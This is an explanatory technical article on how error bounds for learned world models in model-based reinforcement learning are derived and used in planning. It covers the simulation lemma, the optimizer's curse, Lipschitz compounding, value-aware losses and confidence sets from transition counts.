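# Uncertainty in learned world models: how error bounds are derived and used for planning in reinforcement learning

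## What is a learned world model, and what can it be wrong about?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a function fitted to recorded experience that predicts the next state of the environment, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The agent can then use the model to predict the results of a course of action before taking it. Any error in these predictions can affect which actions it chooses.

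*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) traces the idea of a learned world model to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with neural networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own model. The term now also covers video generators and other general-purpose simulators. In reinforcement learning it usually means, more narrowly, a learned transition function and a reward predictor, and this definition makes it possible to state exactly what it means for the model to be wrong.

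### The decision problem

A robot has to cross a room to its charging dock. The floor is divided into one-metre squares, and the dock is six squares east of the start. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are moves of one square north, south, east or west. On dry floor every move succeeds. But the square just north of the dock is wet, and a move south from there succeeds with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, the wheels spin and the robot stays put. These two probabilities form the *transition distribution* for that state and action. In general, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of next state s′ given state s and action a. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, here 1 if the move reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

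These parts, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and a distribution over starting states, make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Anything else that affects what happens next has to be included in the state. For example, if a low battery made the wheels slip more, the state would need to include battery charge.

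The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 the direct route of six moves has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a detour of eight moves has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ], with a from the policy and s′ from P(· | s, a).

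For the wet square and a policy that keeps trying to move south, this becomes V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.98. Theorists usually scale rewards to between 0 and 1, which loses no generality if rewards are bounded. The return then cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

The Bellman equation contains the transition distribution, which the robot does not know. The robot can either learn values directly from experience, without a model, or learn an approximation P̂ of the distribution and compute values with it.

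### From data to model to policy

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure, in which the agent runs an initial policy, records the transitions, fits a model to them, and plans with the model. If the agent can keep acting, it repeats the cycle, because an improved policy tends to reach states that the old one never visited.

When there are few states, a model can be fitted by counting. If the robot has tried to move south from the wet square 50 times and succeeded 41 times, the estimated probability is 41/50 = 0.82. If it has never tried an action in a given state, there is nothing to count. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that assigns equal probability to every state in this case, a convention with no evidence behind it. A table of counts cannot cover camera images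 or joint angles, so a neural network takes the state and action as input and predicts the next state. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and recorded next states or, if the network outputs a probability distribution, raises the probability it assigns to the recorded ones. The network produces a prediction for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the prediction alone does not show whether the training data included similar inputs.

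Many current systems use latent models, in which an encoder compresses each observation into a short vector and the dynamics model predicts the next vector, as *RENEW* (2026) describes. If a single observation does not reveal the whole state, the encoder uses the history of observations and actions.

One of the two main uses of a finished model is *model predictive control*, in which the agent searches for an action each time it has to act. It generates candidate action sequences and feeds each one through the model step by step, using each predicted state as input for the next prediction. Such a simulated sequence is a *rollout*, and its length is the *planning horizon*. The agent adds up the predicted rewards in each rollout, often with a learned value estimate for the rewards beyond the last step (*bootstrapping*). It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and searches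 again from the state it reaches. Errors accumulate within a rollout but don't carry over to the next search, because each search starts from the real state.

*Dyna-style* learning, named after an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991, uses the model to generate training data. In the Dyna-Q version, the agent keeps a table of action values Q(s, a), where each entry estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every real step, it updates the table from the real transition, updates the model, and then makes n more table updates from transitions that the model generates, starting from previously recorded states and actions. To choose an action, it just looks up the one with the highest value for the current state. Some newer methods rely much more on imagined data. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv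 and colleagues, 2026) reports that state-of-the-art systems train the policy on imagined rollouts scored by a learned reward model, without querying the real environment during policy updates. Errors in predicted rewards then matter as well as errors in predicted transitions.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) describe two further families of methods. One differentiates the predicted return through the rollout to improve the policy, and the other uses rollouts to improve value estimates. Each is attractive because it needs less real-world data. They report that the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot with fast and unstable dynamics, learned a racing policy from 11 minutes of real driving, and that this policy clearly outperformed a nonlinear model predictive controller.

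### Chance and ignorance

The robot may be unsure what will happen next for two reasons. The first is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is randomness in the environment itself. On the wet square, the robot cannot predict whether its next move will slip, however often it has been there. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the robot collects more. If a rug lies across the direct route and the robot has never driven over it, the robot does not know what will happen there, even if the rug affects every crossing in the same way.

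Both kinds of uncertainty are present on the wet square. The slip probability is 0.2, and an estimate of it from n tries has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which is 0.08 after 25 tries and 0.008 after 2,500. The epistemic uncertainty has fallen tenfold, but the chance of slipping on the next move is still 0.2. A planner should treat the two differently. It can average over the slips, as the Bellman equation already does, but uncertainty about the rug is a reason either to explore it or to avoid it.

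A model that predicts a single next state cannot represent aleatoric uncertainty. If a patch of ice sends the robot one square left or right with equal chance, the prediction with the smallest squared error is midway between the two squares, where the robot never ends up. The common remedy is a network that outputs a mean and a variance.

A third kind of error occurs when a model is too simple for its environment. Such a model stays wrong however much data it is trained on, so Frauenknecht and colleagues assume "sufficient model capacity" before they treat epistemic uncertainty as an indicator of model error.

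### Measuring the error

The model error at a state and action is the distance between two distributions, P(· | s, a) and P̂(· | s, a). The proofs in this field mostly use *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It equals half the L1 distance:

TV(P, P̂) = ½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|, summed over all next states s′.

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the wet square, the true distribution is (0.8, 0.2) and the estimate from 50 tries is (0.82, 0.18), so the distance is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02.

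Total variation takes no account of how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a move takes the robot exactly 1.00 metre and the model predicts 1.01 metres with certainty. The two distributions share no outcome, so the distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 5 metres. The *Wasserstein distance* repairs this. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. In symbols,

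W₁(P, P̂) = inf E[ d(x, y) ],

where d is the distance between two states and the infimum runs over all joint distributions of x and y in which x follows P and y follows P̂. For the predictions of 1.01 and 5 metres, W₁ is 0.01 metres and 4 metres. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities and the quantity that likelihood training reduces, is infinite in both cases.

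The two distances bound the model's error for different kinds of quantities. If total variation is 0.02, the model's average for any quantity between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.02. If W₁ is 0.02 metres, the same bound holds for any quantity that changes by at most 1 per metre. Wasserstein distance therefore suits physical systems in which nearby states have similar values. It is less informative where value changes sharply over a small distance, such as at the top of a staircase, where a centimetre can determine whether a robot falls. Applying either bound to the value of the next state is a first step towards bounding the return lost to model error.

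### Why planning magnifies errors

In the rug example, all the robot's data come from bare floor, and its model predicts that moves across the rug work like any other move. The predicted return is 0.59 for the direct route across the rug and 0.48 for the detour, so the planner chooses the direct route. If the wheels tangle in the fringe, the real return is 0. The model could make this error even if it predicted every recorded transition perfectly, because none of them took place on the rug.

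If the model had instead wrongly predicted a tangle on a harmless rug, the robot would have taken the detour, lost 0.11 of return, and received exactly the return the model had predicted. Optimisation favours plans whose return the model overestimates over those whose return it underestimates. The result, called *model exploitation*, is a policy that fits the model's errors and has a higher predicted return than real return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recounts that writers on control described policies as exploiting uncertain regions of a model as early as the 1990s, and that the set phrase took hold after 2018.

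Under the same paper's stricter definition, a model is exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but worse in the model. For finite state and action spaces, the paper proves that such a pair exists in any sufficiently rich set of policies, such as all stationary policies or all nearly optimal ones. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy exactly as reality does, and trivial cases in which all policies score the same. However, the difference in ranking may be tiny, and a given planner may never come across it.

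An agent tends to overestimate the return of the plan it chooses even when its predictions have no systematic error. Suppose it compares ten equally good plans, and each predicted return equals the true return plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest of the ten errors. That largest error averages about 1.54. The chosen plan is overrated unless all ten errors are negative, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024.

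*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions. Its figures, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, put the average overestimate at 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. The overestimate keeps growing slowly as options are added. The same calculation gives about 3.24 for 1,000 options, and a planner may well compare thousands of action sequences. In general, the chosen plan's predicted return is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, while its true return is no higher. The chosen plan is therefore overrated by at least as much as the best plan, whose error averages zero.

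With ten equal plans, the agent loses no real return but gets less than it predicted. It can lose return when the plans differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original article's figure of 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation.) Wider gaps between the plans reduce the overrating further. So does positive correlation between the errors, which matters for world models because plans that share their first few steps also share the errors in those steps. The figure of 1.54 therefore illustrates the mechanism and does not predict how much a real planner will overrate its plans.

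Unequal errors have the opposite effect, because selection steers the agent towards the places where its model is least reliable. If nine of the ten equal plans run through well-explored territory, with an error of standard deviation 0.1, and one runs through unexplored territory, with an error of standard deviation 1, the agent picks the unexplored plan about 44% of the time instead of 10%. When it does, it overrates that plan by about 0.9 on average.

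How much this happens in practice depends on the model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The model was accurate on this one task, but the paper cautions that models for other tasks may be less accurate.

### Proved bounds and uncertainty estimates

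To discount an optimistic prediction by the right amount, the agent has to know how large the error might be. Researchers answer this question in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

A *bound* is a statement proved under stated assumptions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, for example, assumes that rewards lie in [0, 1] and that the total variation distance between model and reality is at most δ for every state and action. It proves that if 1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ), where γ is the discount factor, then no pair of policies exists in which one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this holds for any ε above about 0.1, where returns can reach 10. At γ = 0.99, ε must be above about 10, where returns can reach 100. Because δ covers every state and action, including those on the rug, it can't be determined from drives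 across bare floor without a further assumption about how rugs resemble floors.

An *uncertainty estimate*, u(s, a), is a number that the agent can compute, such as the disagreement among several separately trained models. It is not proven to be an upper bound on the true error. If all the models make the same mistake when extrapolating from bare floor to a rug, their disagreement will be small even though they are all wrong.

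Practical methods often combine an error bound with an uncertainty estimate. Frauenknecht and colleagues start from a bound on the overestimate of return, which depends on the largest total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics in the region where the agent uses the model. Measuring this distance requires knowing the true dynamics, so they substitute an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and cut off rollouts where it exceeds a threshold. The guarantee then holds only to the extent that a low estimate means a low error, which has to be established by experiment.

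## How much return does a given model error cost?

If the total variation distance between a model and reality is at most δ for every state and action, the *simulation lemma* limits how far the model's predicted return for any fixed policy can be from the real one. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in their 2002 paper on efficient exploration, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their version assumed a limit on the error in each transition probability, and later authors restated it for the distance between whole distributions.

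### The simulation lemma

Fix a policy, and let V(s) be its true value and V̂(s) its value in the model. Assume at first that the agent knows the rewards. Subtracting the two Bellman equations leaves γ times the difference between two averages, that of V(s′) under P and that of V̂(s′) under P̂. These differ in both the distribution and the function. Adding and subtracting the average of V under P̂ separates the two differences:

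V(s) − V̂(s) = γ ( E_P[V] − E_P̂[V] ) + γ E_P̂[ V − V̂ ].

The first bracket compares averages of the same function under two distributions. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the bracket is at most δ/(1 − γ). The last term is the gap at the next state, which cannot exceed D, the largest gap at any state. So D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

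If the model also predicts rewards, with an error of at most ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is for the number of steps on which the model can be wrong, and the other is for the return that can be lost at each of those steps. A reward error changes the return only by its own size at each step, because it does not put the simulated robot in the wrong state. At γ = 0.99, where returns can reach 100, a reward error of 0.01 changes the return by at most 1, while a transition error of δ = 0.01 gives a bound of 99.

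### The telescoping identity

Behind the lemma is an exact formula. Imagine a robot whose first t moves have real outcomes and whose later moves have outcomes drawn from the model. Let J_t be its expected return. Then J_0 is the predicted return Ĵ, and J_t approaches the real return J as t grows. J_t and J_{t+1} differ in the outcome of a single move. In both cases the robot reaches the same state by the same real path, draws one next state from P̂ or from P, and collects V̂ from then on. When these differences are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, like the sections of a telescope sliding together:

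J − Ĵ = Σ γ^(t+1) E[ E_P[V̂(s′)] − E_P̂[V̂(s′)] ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …,

where the outer average runs over the states and actions that the policy meets at step t in reality.

On the wet square, a move south reaches the dock with probability 0.8 in reality and 0.82 in the model. The reward depends on the outcome, so it is included in the outcome's value. In the model, reaching the dock is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.881, a difference of 0.119. The model shifts 0.02 of probability from staying put to reaching the dock, so each attempt contributes an error of 0.0024. The real robot makes 1.22 attempts on average, after discounting, so the total error is 0.0029. Computing the two values directly gives 0.9756 in reality and 0.9785 in the model, which differ by the same amount. The simulation lemma gives a bound of 2.0, nearly 700 times as much, because it allows for ten attempts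 and a difference of 10 between the outcomes.

The derivation also works the other way round, with the model's moves first and the real ones afterwards. The path is then the model's, and the value function is the true one. Jamieson, in a University of Washington lecture, writes this version with matrices:

Q − Q̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V,

where the inverse adds up the discounted visits along the model's path. Both versions are exact, but they call for different knowledge. In the real-path version the agent can compute V̂, but it doesn't know the path until it has acted. A model can therefore be badly wrong in places where the policy never really goes, at no cost to the prediction for that policy. In the model-path version the agent can generate the path before it acts, which is why pessimistic planners build their reward penalties on it. It does not know V, however, and has to put an upper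 limit in its place. The model's path may also run through states that no real robot can reach, so that no recorded data could reveal the error there.

### A tight bound

With an L1 error of 0.1 (δ = 0.05) and γ = 0.99, the simulation lemma gives a bound of 495, although returns can differ by at most 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the excess to the recursion, which adds δ to the share of misplaced probability at every step. That share is tδ after t steps, so with δ = 0.01 it reaches an impossible 200% after 200 steps.

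Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap* of two distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance. On the wet square, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.82, 0.18) overlap by 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98. If a real robot and a simulated one start in the same state, their distributions overlap by at least 1 − δ after one step. At least a fraction 1 − δ of this shared probability remains shared after the next step, and so on, which leaves an overlap of at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. This is 0.13 after 200 steps with δ = 0.01, and it never falls below zero. On the shared part, real and predicted rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, they differ by at most 1. Summing over all steps gives

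|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the two bounds compare as follows:

| L1 error | δ | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The classical bound is the best linear approximation to the tight bound near zero error, so the two nearly agree in the first row. They differ noticeably once δ is comparable to 1 − γ.

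An example with two states shows that no smaller bound can hold in general. In reality, the robot stays in state 1 forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100 with γ = 0.99. In the model, it slips with probability δ at each step into state 2, where it stays forever and earns nothing. The L1 error is 2δ, and the predicted return is 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), or 50.3 for δ = 0.01. The gap between the two returns equals the tight bound. The model error works like a stronger discount, because the expected discounted reward is multiplied by 0.9801 at each step instead of 0.99, which roughly halves the effective horizon.

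Lobel and Parr prove a version for undiscounted tasks that end after H steps. For H = 100 and δ = 0.01, it gives a bound of 36.6, compared with 49.5 from the classical argument. "Tight" means that no better bound can be derived from δ, ε_R and the horizon alone. An agent that knows more, such as how little the outcomes on the wet square differ in value, can still derive a much smaller bound.

### From predicting to choosing

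The bounds so far compare one policy in two worlds. An agent that optimises in its model needs to compare two policies in the real world: the truly best policy π* and the policy π̂ that is best in the model. Its loss splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted return. Each of the other two is a prediction error for a fixed policy, so the loss is at most twice the bound. The factor of two allows for a predicted return that is too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. In the rug example, only the chosen policy's return was mispredicted, and the sum is 0 − 0.11 + 0.59 = 0.48, the return of the missed detour.

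For an L1 error of 0.02 at γ = 0.99, twice the tight bound is 99.5 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the agent needs δ below about 0.0005, or roughly one misplaced transition in 1,900. The amount of data required depends on the size of the state space and the assumptions.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates each candidate plan for H steps and then scores the result between 0 and 1. If each simulated step has an error of at most ε_sim and the scoring has an error of at most ε_eval, the total error per candidate is at most min(1, H ε_sim) + ε_eval. By the same argument, the agent loses at most twice this bound, and it loses nothing if the gap between the best and second-best candidates is more than twice the bound. If the agent instead uses a predictor trained to output the final score directly, with error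 ε_w, it loses at most 2ε_w, with no factor of H. The proof does not show whether ε_w is smaller than the total error from simulating and scoring, which has to be tested empirically.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, applied the model-path version to both policies. They wanted a model that would work for tasks whose rewards were not yet specified, so they could not know π* or π̂ during training. They instead used an exploration policy that maximizes the average model error in simulation, since no other policy can have a larger one. The resulting bound is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times that average error, measured in total variation distance. At γ = 0.99, the bound is below the trivial limit of 100 only if the average error is below about 0.0025.

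### When small errors grow

In total variation, a prediction that is one centimetre off counts as completely wrong, so these bounds are useless for a robot with exact positions. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the Wasserstein distance and added an assumption of smoothness. A transition function is *K-Lipschitz* if two robots that start a distance d apart and take the same action end up at most Kd apart. (If outcomes are random, the distance is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions.)

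Let Δ be the largest one-step Wasserstein error. At each step of a rollout, the transition function stretches the existing error by a factor of at most K, and the model adds a new error of at most Δ. For a fixed sequence of n actions, the error is therefore at most

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

K can be the model's constant or that of the real dynamics, whichever is smaller. As the number of steps increases, the error bound levels off at Δ/(1 − K) if K is below 1, grows linearly if K = 1, and grows geometrically if K is above 1. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the bound after 50 steps is 10 centimetres for K = 0.9, 50 centimetres for K = 1 and 11.6 metres for K = 1.1. A ball rolling into a bowl is an example of dynamics with K below 1, and a ball balanced on a ridge is an example with K above 1.

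Geometric growth is consistent with the overlap argument because total variation is at its maximum as soon as the two positions differ at all, whereas Wasserstein distance can start small and grow as the positions move apart.

If the reward changes by at most K_R per metre and γK is below 1, the error in value is at most

γ K_R Δ / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γK) ).

For K = 1, this bound is the simulation lemma with K_R Δ in place of δ. Asadi and colleagues show that it is exact for deterministic linear dynamics with a linear reward.

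A policy that reacts to the state can stretch errors further, because a robot in a slightly wrong position also takes a slightly wrong action. Timor and colleagues prove a bound for this case, assuming deterministic dynamics and a learned reward model. The stretching factor becomes L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy, and the bound holds only if γ times this factor is below 1. At γ = 0.99 and L_π = 0.5, that requires dynamics that shrink every difference by about a third at each step. The behavior outside this range remains an open question. The condition is stricter than many real controllers need, because L_π measures how strongly a policy reacts but not in which direction, so a steering correction that brings the robot back on course counts the same as an equally strong one that takes it further off.

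Timor and colleagues checked their bound on 525 artificial problems, and it held in all of them. In the worst cases, the actual error came within 0.1% of the bound. At the median, however, the bound was about 29 times the actual error on linear control problems and about 286 times on a synthetic benchmark. The bound therefore predicts the loss in a typical case poorly, even when all its assumptions hold.

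*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives an amplification factor for models whose state is a network of connected agents or tools. The factor is a measure of how densely the network is connected, multiplied by the size of the model's weights. The paper's bound on lost return grows faster than linearly with the horizon if γ times the amplification rate exceeds 1. In the experiments, the factor did not predict which rollouts diverged. None of the three runs on fully connected networks diverged, even though their factor was by far the highest at 225, while all three runs diverged on networks with a few heavily connected hubs, which had a factor of 24.

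### The effect of the training loss

Nan Jiang (2024) argues in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that theory gives little support to the common belief that world-model errors compound quickly, the reason many methods simulate fewer than ten steps. The simulation lemma contains the square of the horizon, but one of the two factors appears only because returns grow with the horizon. As a fraction of the highest possible return, the error is at most γδ/(1 − γ), which is linear in the horizon.

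According to Jiang, linear growth is the best one can hope for in general. The two-state example supports this, since for small δ its error is almost exactly γδ/(1 − γ) of the highest return. Error bounds grow at least this fast for nearly all methods that learn from single transitions, including those that learn values without a model. When the goal is to find a good policy, the bounds for popular model-free methods are often quadratic on the same relative scale.

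Jiang attributes the poor results to the usual training loss, which does not make the one-step error small in the sense that the lemma requires. In the theory, the model outputs a distribution, and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions. With enough data and a rich enough class of models, this makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence small. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then makes the total variation distance small too. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a total variation distance of at most 0.01 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0002. The guarantee is also an average over the recorded data, so it carries over to a new policy only if the data cover the states and actions that policy visits.

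Luo and colleagues make this last condition explicit in their version of the lemma. Their bound has one term for the average model error on the data and another for the divergence ε_π between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The second term is 2√2·√ε_π/(1 − γ)² and does not shrink as the model fits the recorded data better. At γ = 0.99, it stays below 100 only if ε_π is below about 0.0000125, so the bound covers only policies nearly identical to the old one.

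Many models predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. A small squared distance doesn't imply a small total variation distance. On the patch of ice, for example, such a model predicts the impossible midpoint. In a rollout, that point becomes the input for the next prediction, although the training data contain nothing like it. Jiang cites 2017 work by Erik Talvitie in which models of video-game images produced configurations that the real game could never reach, and errors often grew rapidly afterwards.

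Squared error is a sound choice if the value function in the model is smooth. If V̂ changes by at most L per unit of distance, a prediction off by a distance d changes the value by at most Ld, and the telescoping identity turns this into a bound on return. Linear control problems meet this condition, and models that use squared error work there in theory and in practice.

Jiang presents this as one possible explanation, but it is incomplete. In a deterministic environment, even a likelihood-trained model that outputs a normal distribution is at a total variation distance of 1 from the true dynamics, because a normal distribution gives any single point zero probability. Any useful guarantee there has to depend on smoothness, whatever loss the model was trained with, and small errors can still grow geometrically when K is above 1.

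### Errors that affect value

In the telescoping identity, a model error affects the error in return only if it changes the expected value of the next state. If a television in the room shows static, a model trained to predict camera images will use much of its capacity on the static, which has no effect on the route to the dock. A model that omits the television has a much larger prediction error but can still have no error in return.

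In 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch*. Their experiments showed that a model's accuracy can correlate poorly with the performance of a controller that uses it, as *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) recounts. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that the field is repeating the mistake when it ranks world models by the visual quality of the video they generate.

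*Value-aware model learning*, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the loss. For each recorded state and action, it takes the largest difference in expected next-state value that any function in a chosen set 𝒱 can produce:

sup over V in 𝒱 of | E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)] |.

Training minimises the average square of this quantity over the data. The quantity is the total variation distance if 𝒱 contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance if 𝒱 contains all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If 𝒱 is a smaller set that contains only plausible value functions, the loss ignores model errors that don't affect the expected value of any function in the set. Zhu and colleagues note that for such a set, a low Wasserstein distance still guarantees a low value-aware loss, but the loss can be low even when the distance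 is high.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later version by Farahmand that replaces the whole set with the agent's current value estimate. Other methods weight the ordinary prediction loss by the gradient of the value estimate, so that errors in directions where value changes steeply count more. All of these methods depend on a value function that the agent is still learning, so a model that is accurate for the current estimate may be wrong once the estimate changes.

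MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model, does not compare states. In the simplified form that Jiang analyses, training replays recorded actions in the model and compares only predicted and recorded rewards. Jiang shows that this can favour a wrong model when outcomes are random. Suppose the first move leads to room A or room C with equal chance. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse. A wrong model predicts a room B in which both actions give ½. If the recorded actions are random, the wrong model's squared error is ¼. The true model's is ½, because it picks A or C at random, independently of the room entered in the recording. Yet the wrong model predicts a return of ½ for the best policy, whose real return is 1.

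In deterministic environments the loss is correct given unlimited data, but it can require an enormous amount. Jiang constructs a wrong model that predicts a reward of 100 for going right at all H steps, when the real reward is 0. The model's predictions are correct for every other action sequence, so a random sequence exposes the error with probability 1 in 2^H.

No loss function can correct a model error if the data contain no information about it. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model, written as program code, that matched reality to within 10⁻⁹ at every tested point but captured almost none of the attainable return. The code lacked one rule, and the test sample included no situations where that rule applied. The paper concludes that reweighting the loss could not have recovered the rule, and recommends changing the test distribution.

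Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, combine a value-aware loss with a search for new data. They treat training as a game in which an opponent picks the policy whose predicted return is most wrong and the model tries to make that largest gap small:

min over models P̂ of max over policies π of | J(π) − Ĵ(π) |.

Searching all policies for the largest gap takes a lot of computation, so the method uses the telescoping identity. If the expected value of the next state is smooth, with Lipschitz constant L_v, each step adds at most γL_v times the one-step Wasserstein error to the gap. The largest gap is then at most γL_v times the highest return in an artificial task, in which the robot moves through the real environment and receives the model's one-step error as its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning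 algorithm can search for a policy that does well at this task. The method alternates between estimating the error with a second network, collecting data where the error is large, and retraining the model.

In five simulated control environments, Dann and colleagues compared this method with a model trained on data that under-represented sensitive situations such as ground contact and joint limits. Their method reduced prediction error in those situations by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, it made the trade-off that a value-aware objective should make: average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

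In a second experiment, each method learned a model from a million steps of experience, and a new policy then trained entirely inside that model. The policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks with the new method. They failed on three when the model was trained by likelihood and the data came from an ordinary reward-seeking policy. The competing methods also collected different data in both experiments, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from changing the loss.

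## Where do provable bounds on model error come from?

The bounds on lost return require a known limit on the model error. An agent has to derive that limit from data, using an assumption about how the transitions it has recorded relate to those it has not. The result is usually a *confidence set*, a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α if the assumptions hold, where α is the failure probability (0.05 for 95% confidence). Stronger assumptions let the agent generalise further from its data but are more likely to be false.

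### Counting transitions

When there are finitely many states, the agent can estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency. An inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 limits the error of the whole estimated distribution. For n independent samples of one state-action pair with S possible next states, *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) gives it as

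Pr( ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

The proof uses the fact that half the L1 distance is the largest error in the probability of any event. An event is a subset of the S next states, so there are 2^S of them, and the model cannot be wrong about the empty set or the full set. For each of the others, the observed frequency is an average of n zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of such averages, puts the probability of an overestimate of ε/2 or more at no more than exp(−nε²/2). Adding these probabilities over all events, a step known as a *union bound*, gives the result. Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for ε gives

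‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ √( 2 ln((2^S − 2)/α) / n ).

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. With 10 possible next states, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 39% more samples. The required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to S, the number of possible next states, so with 1,000 possible next states instead of 10, the agent needs about 70 times as many samples for the same bound. Knowing in advance that a robot can reach only the neighbouring squares therefore greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

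The original inequality also has a sharper form for uneven distributions, restated in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018). If one next state has probability 0.99, the agent needs fewer than half as many samples for the same error bound. But it has to know that the distribution is this uneven to use the sharper form. Mardia and colleagues also prove tighter bounds for cases with many possible outcomes.

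### From 1,000 samples to a bound on value

With 10 possible next states, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the L1 bound is √(2 × 9.93 / 1,000), or about 0.14, so the total variation distance δ is at most 0.07. If every state-action pair had an error of 0.07 at γ = 0.99, Lobel and Parr's tight bound on the value error would be about 87, where returns can reach 100. Reducing that bound to 10 requires a δ of at most 0.0011, which takes about 3.9 million samples per pair.

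This calculation covers one state-action pair at a time. In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the L1 bound has to hold for all 10,000 pairs at once, so each pair can have a failure probability of only 0.05/10,000. That raises the requirement to 7.6 million samples per pair, or 76 billion in total.

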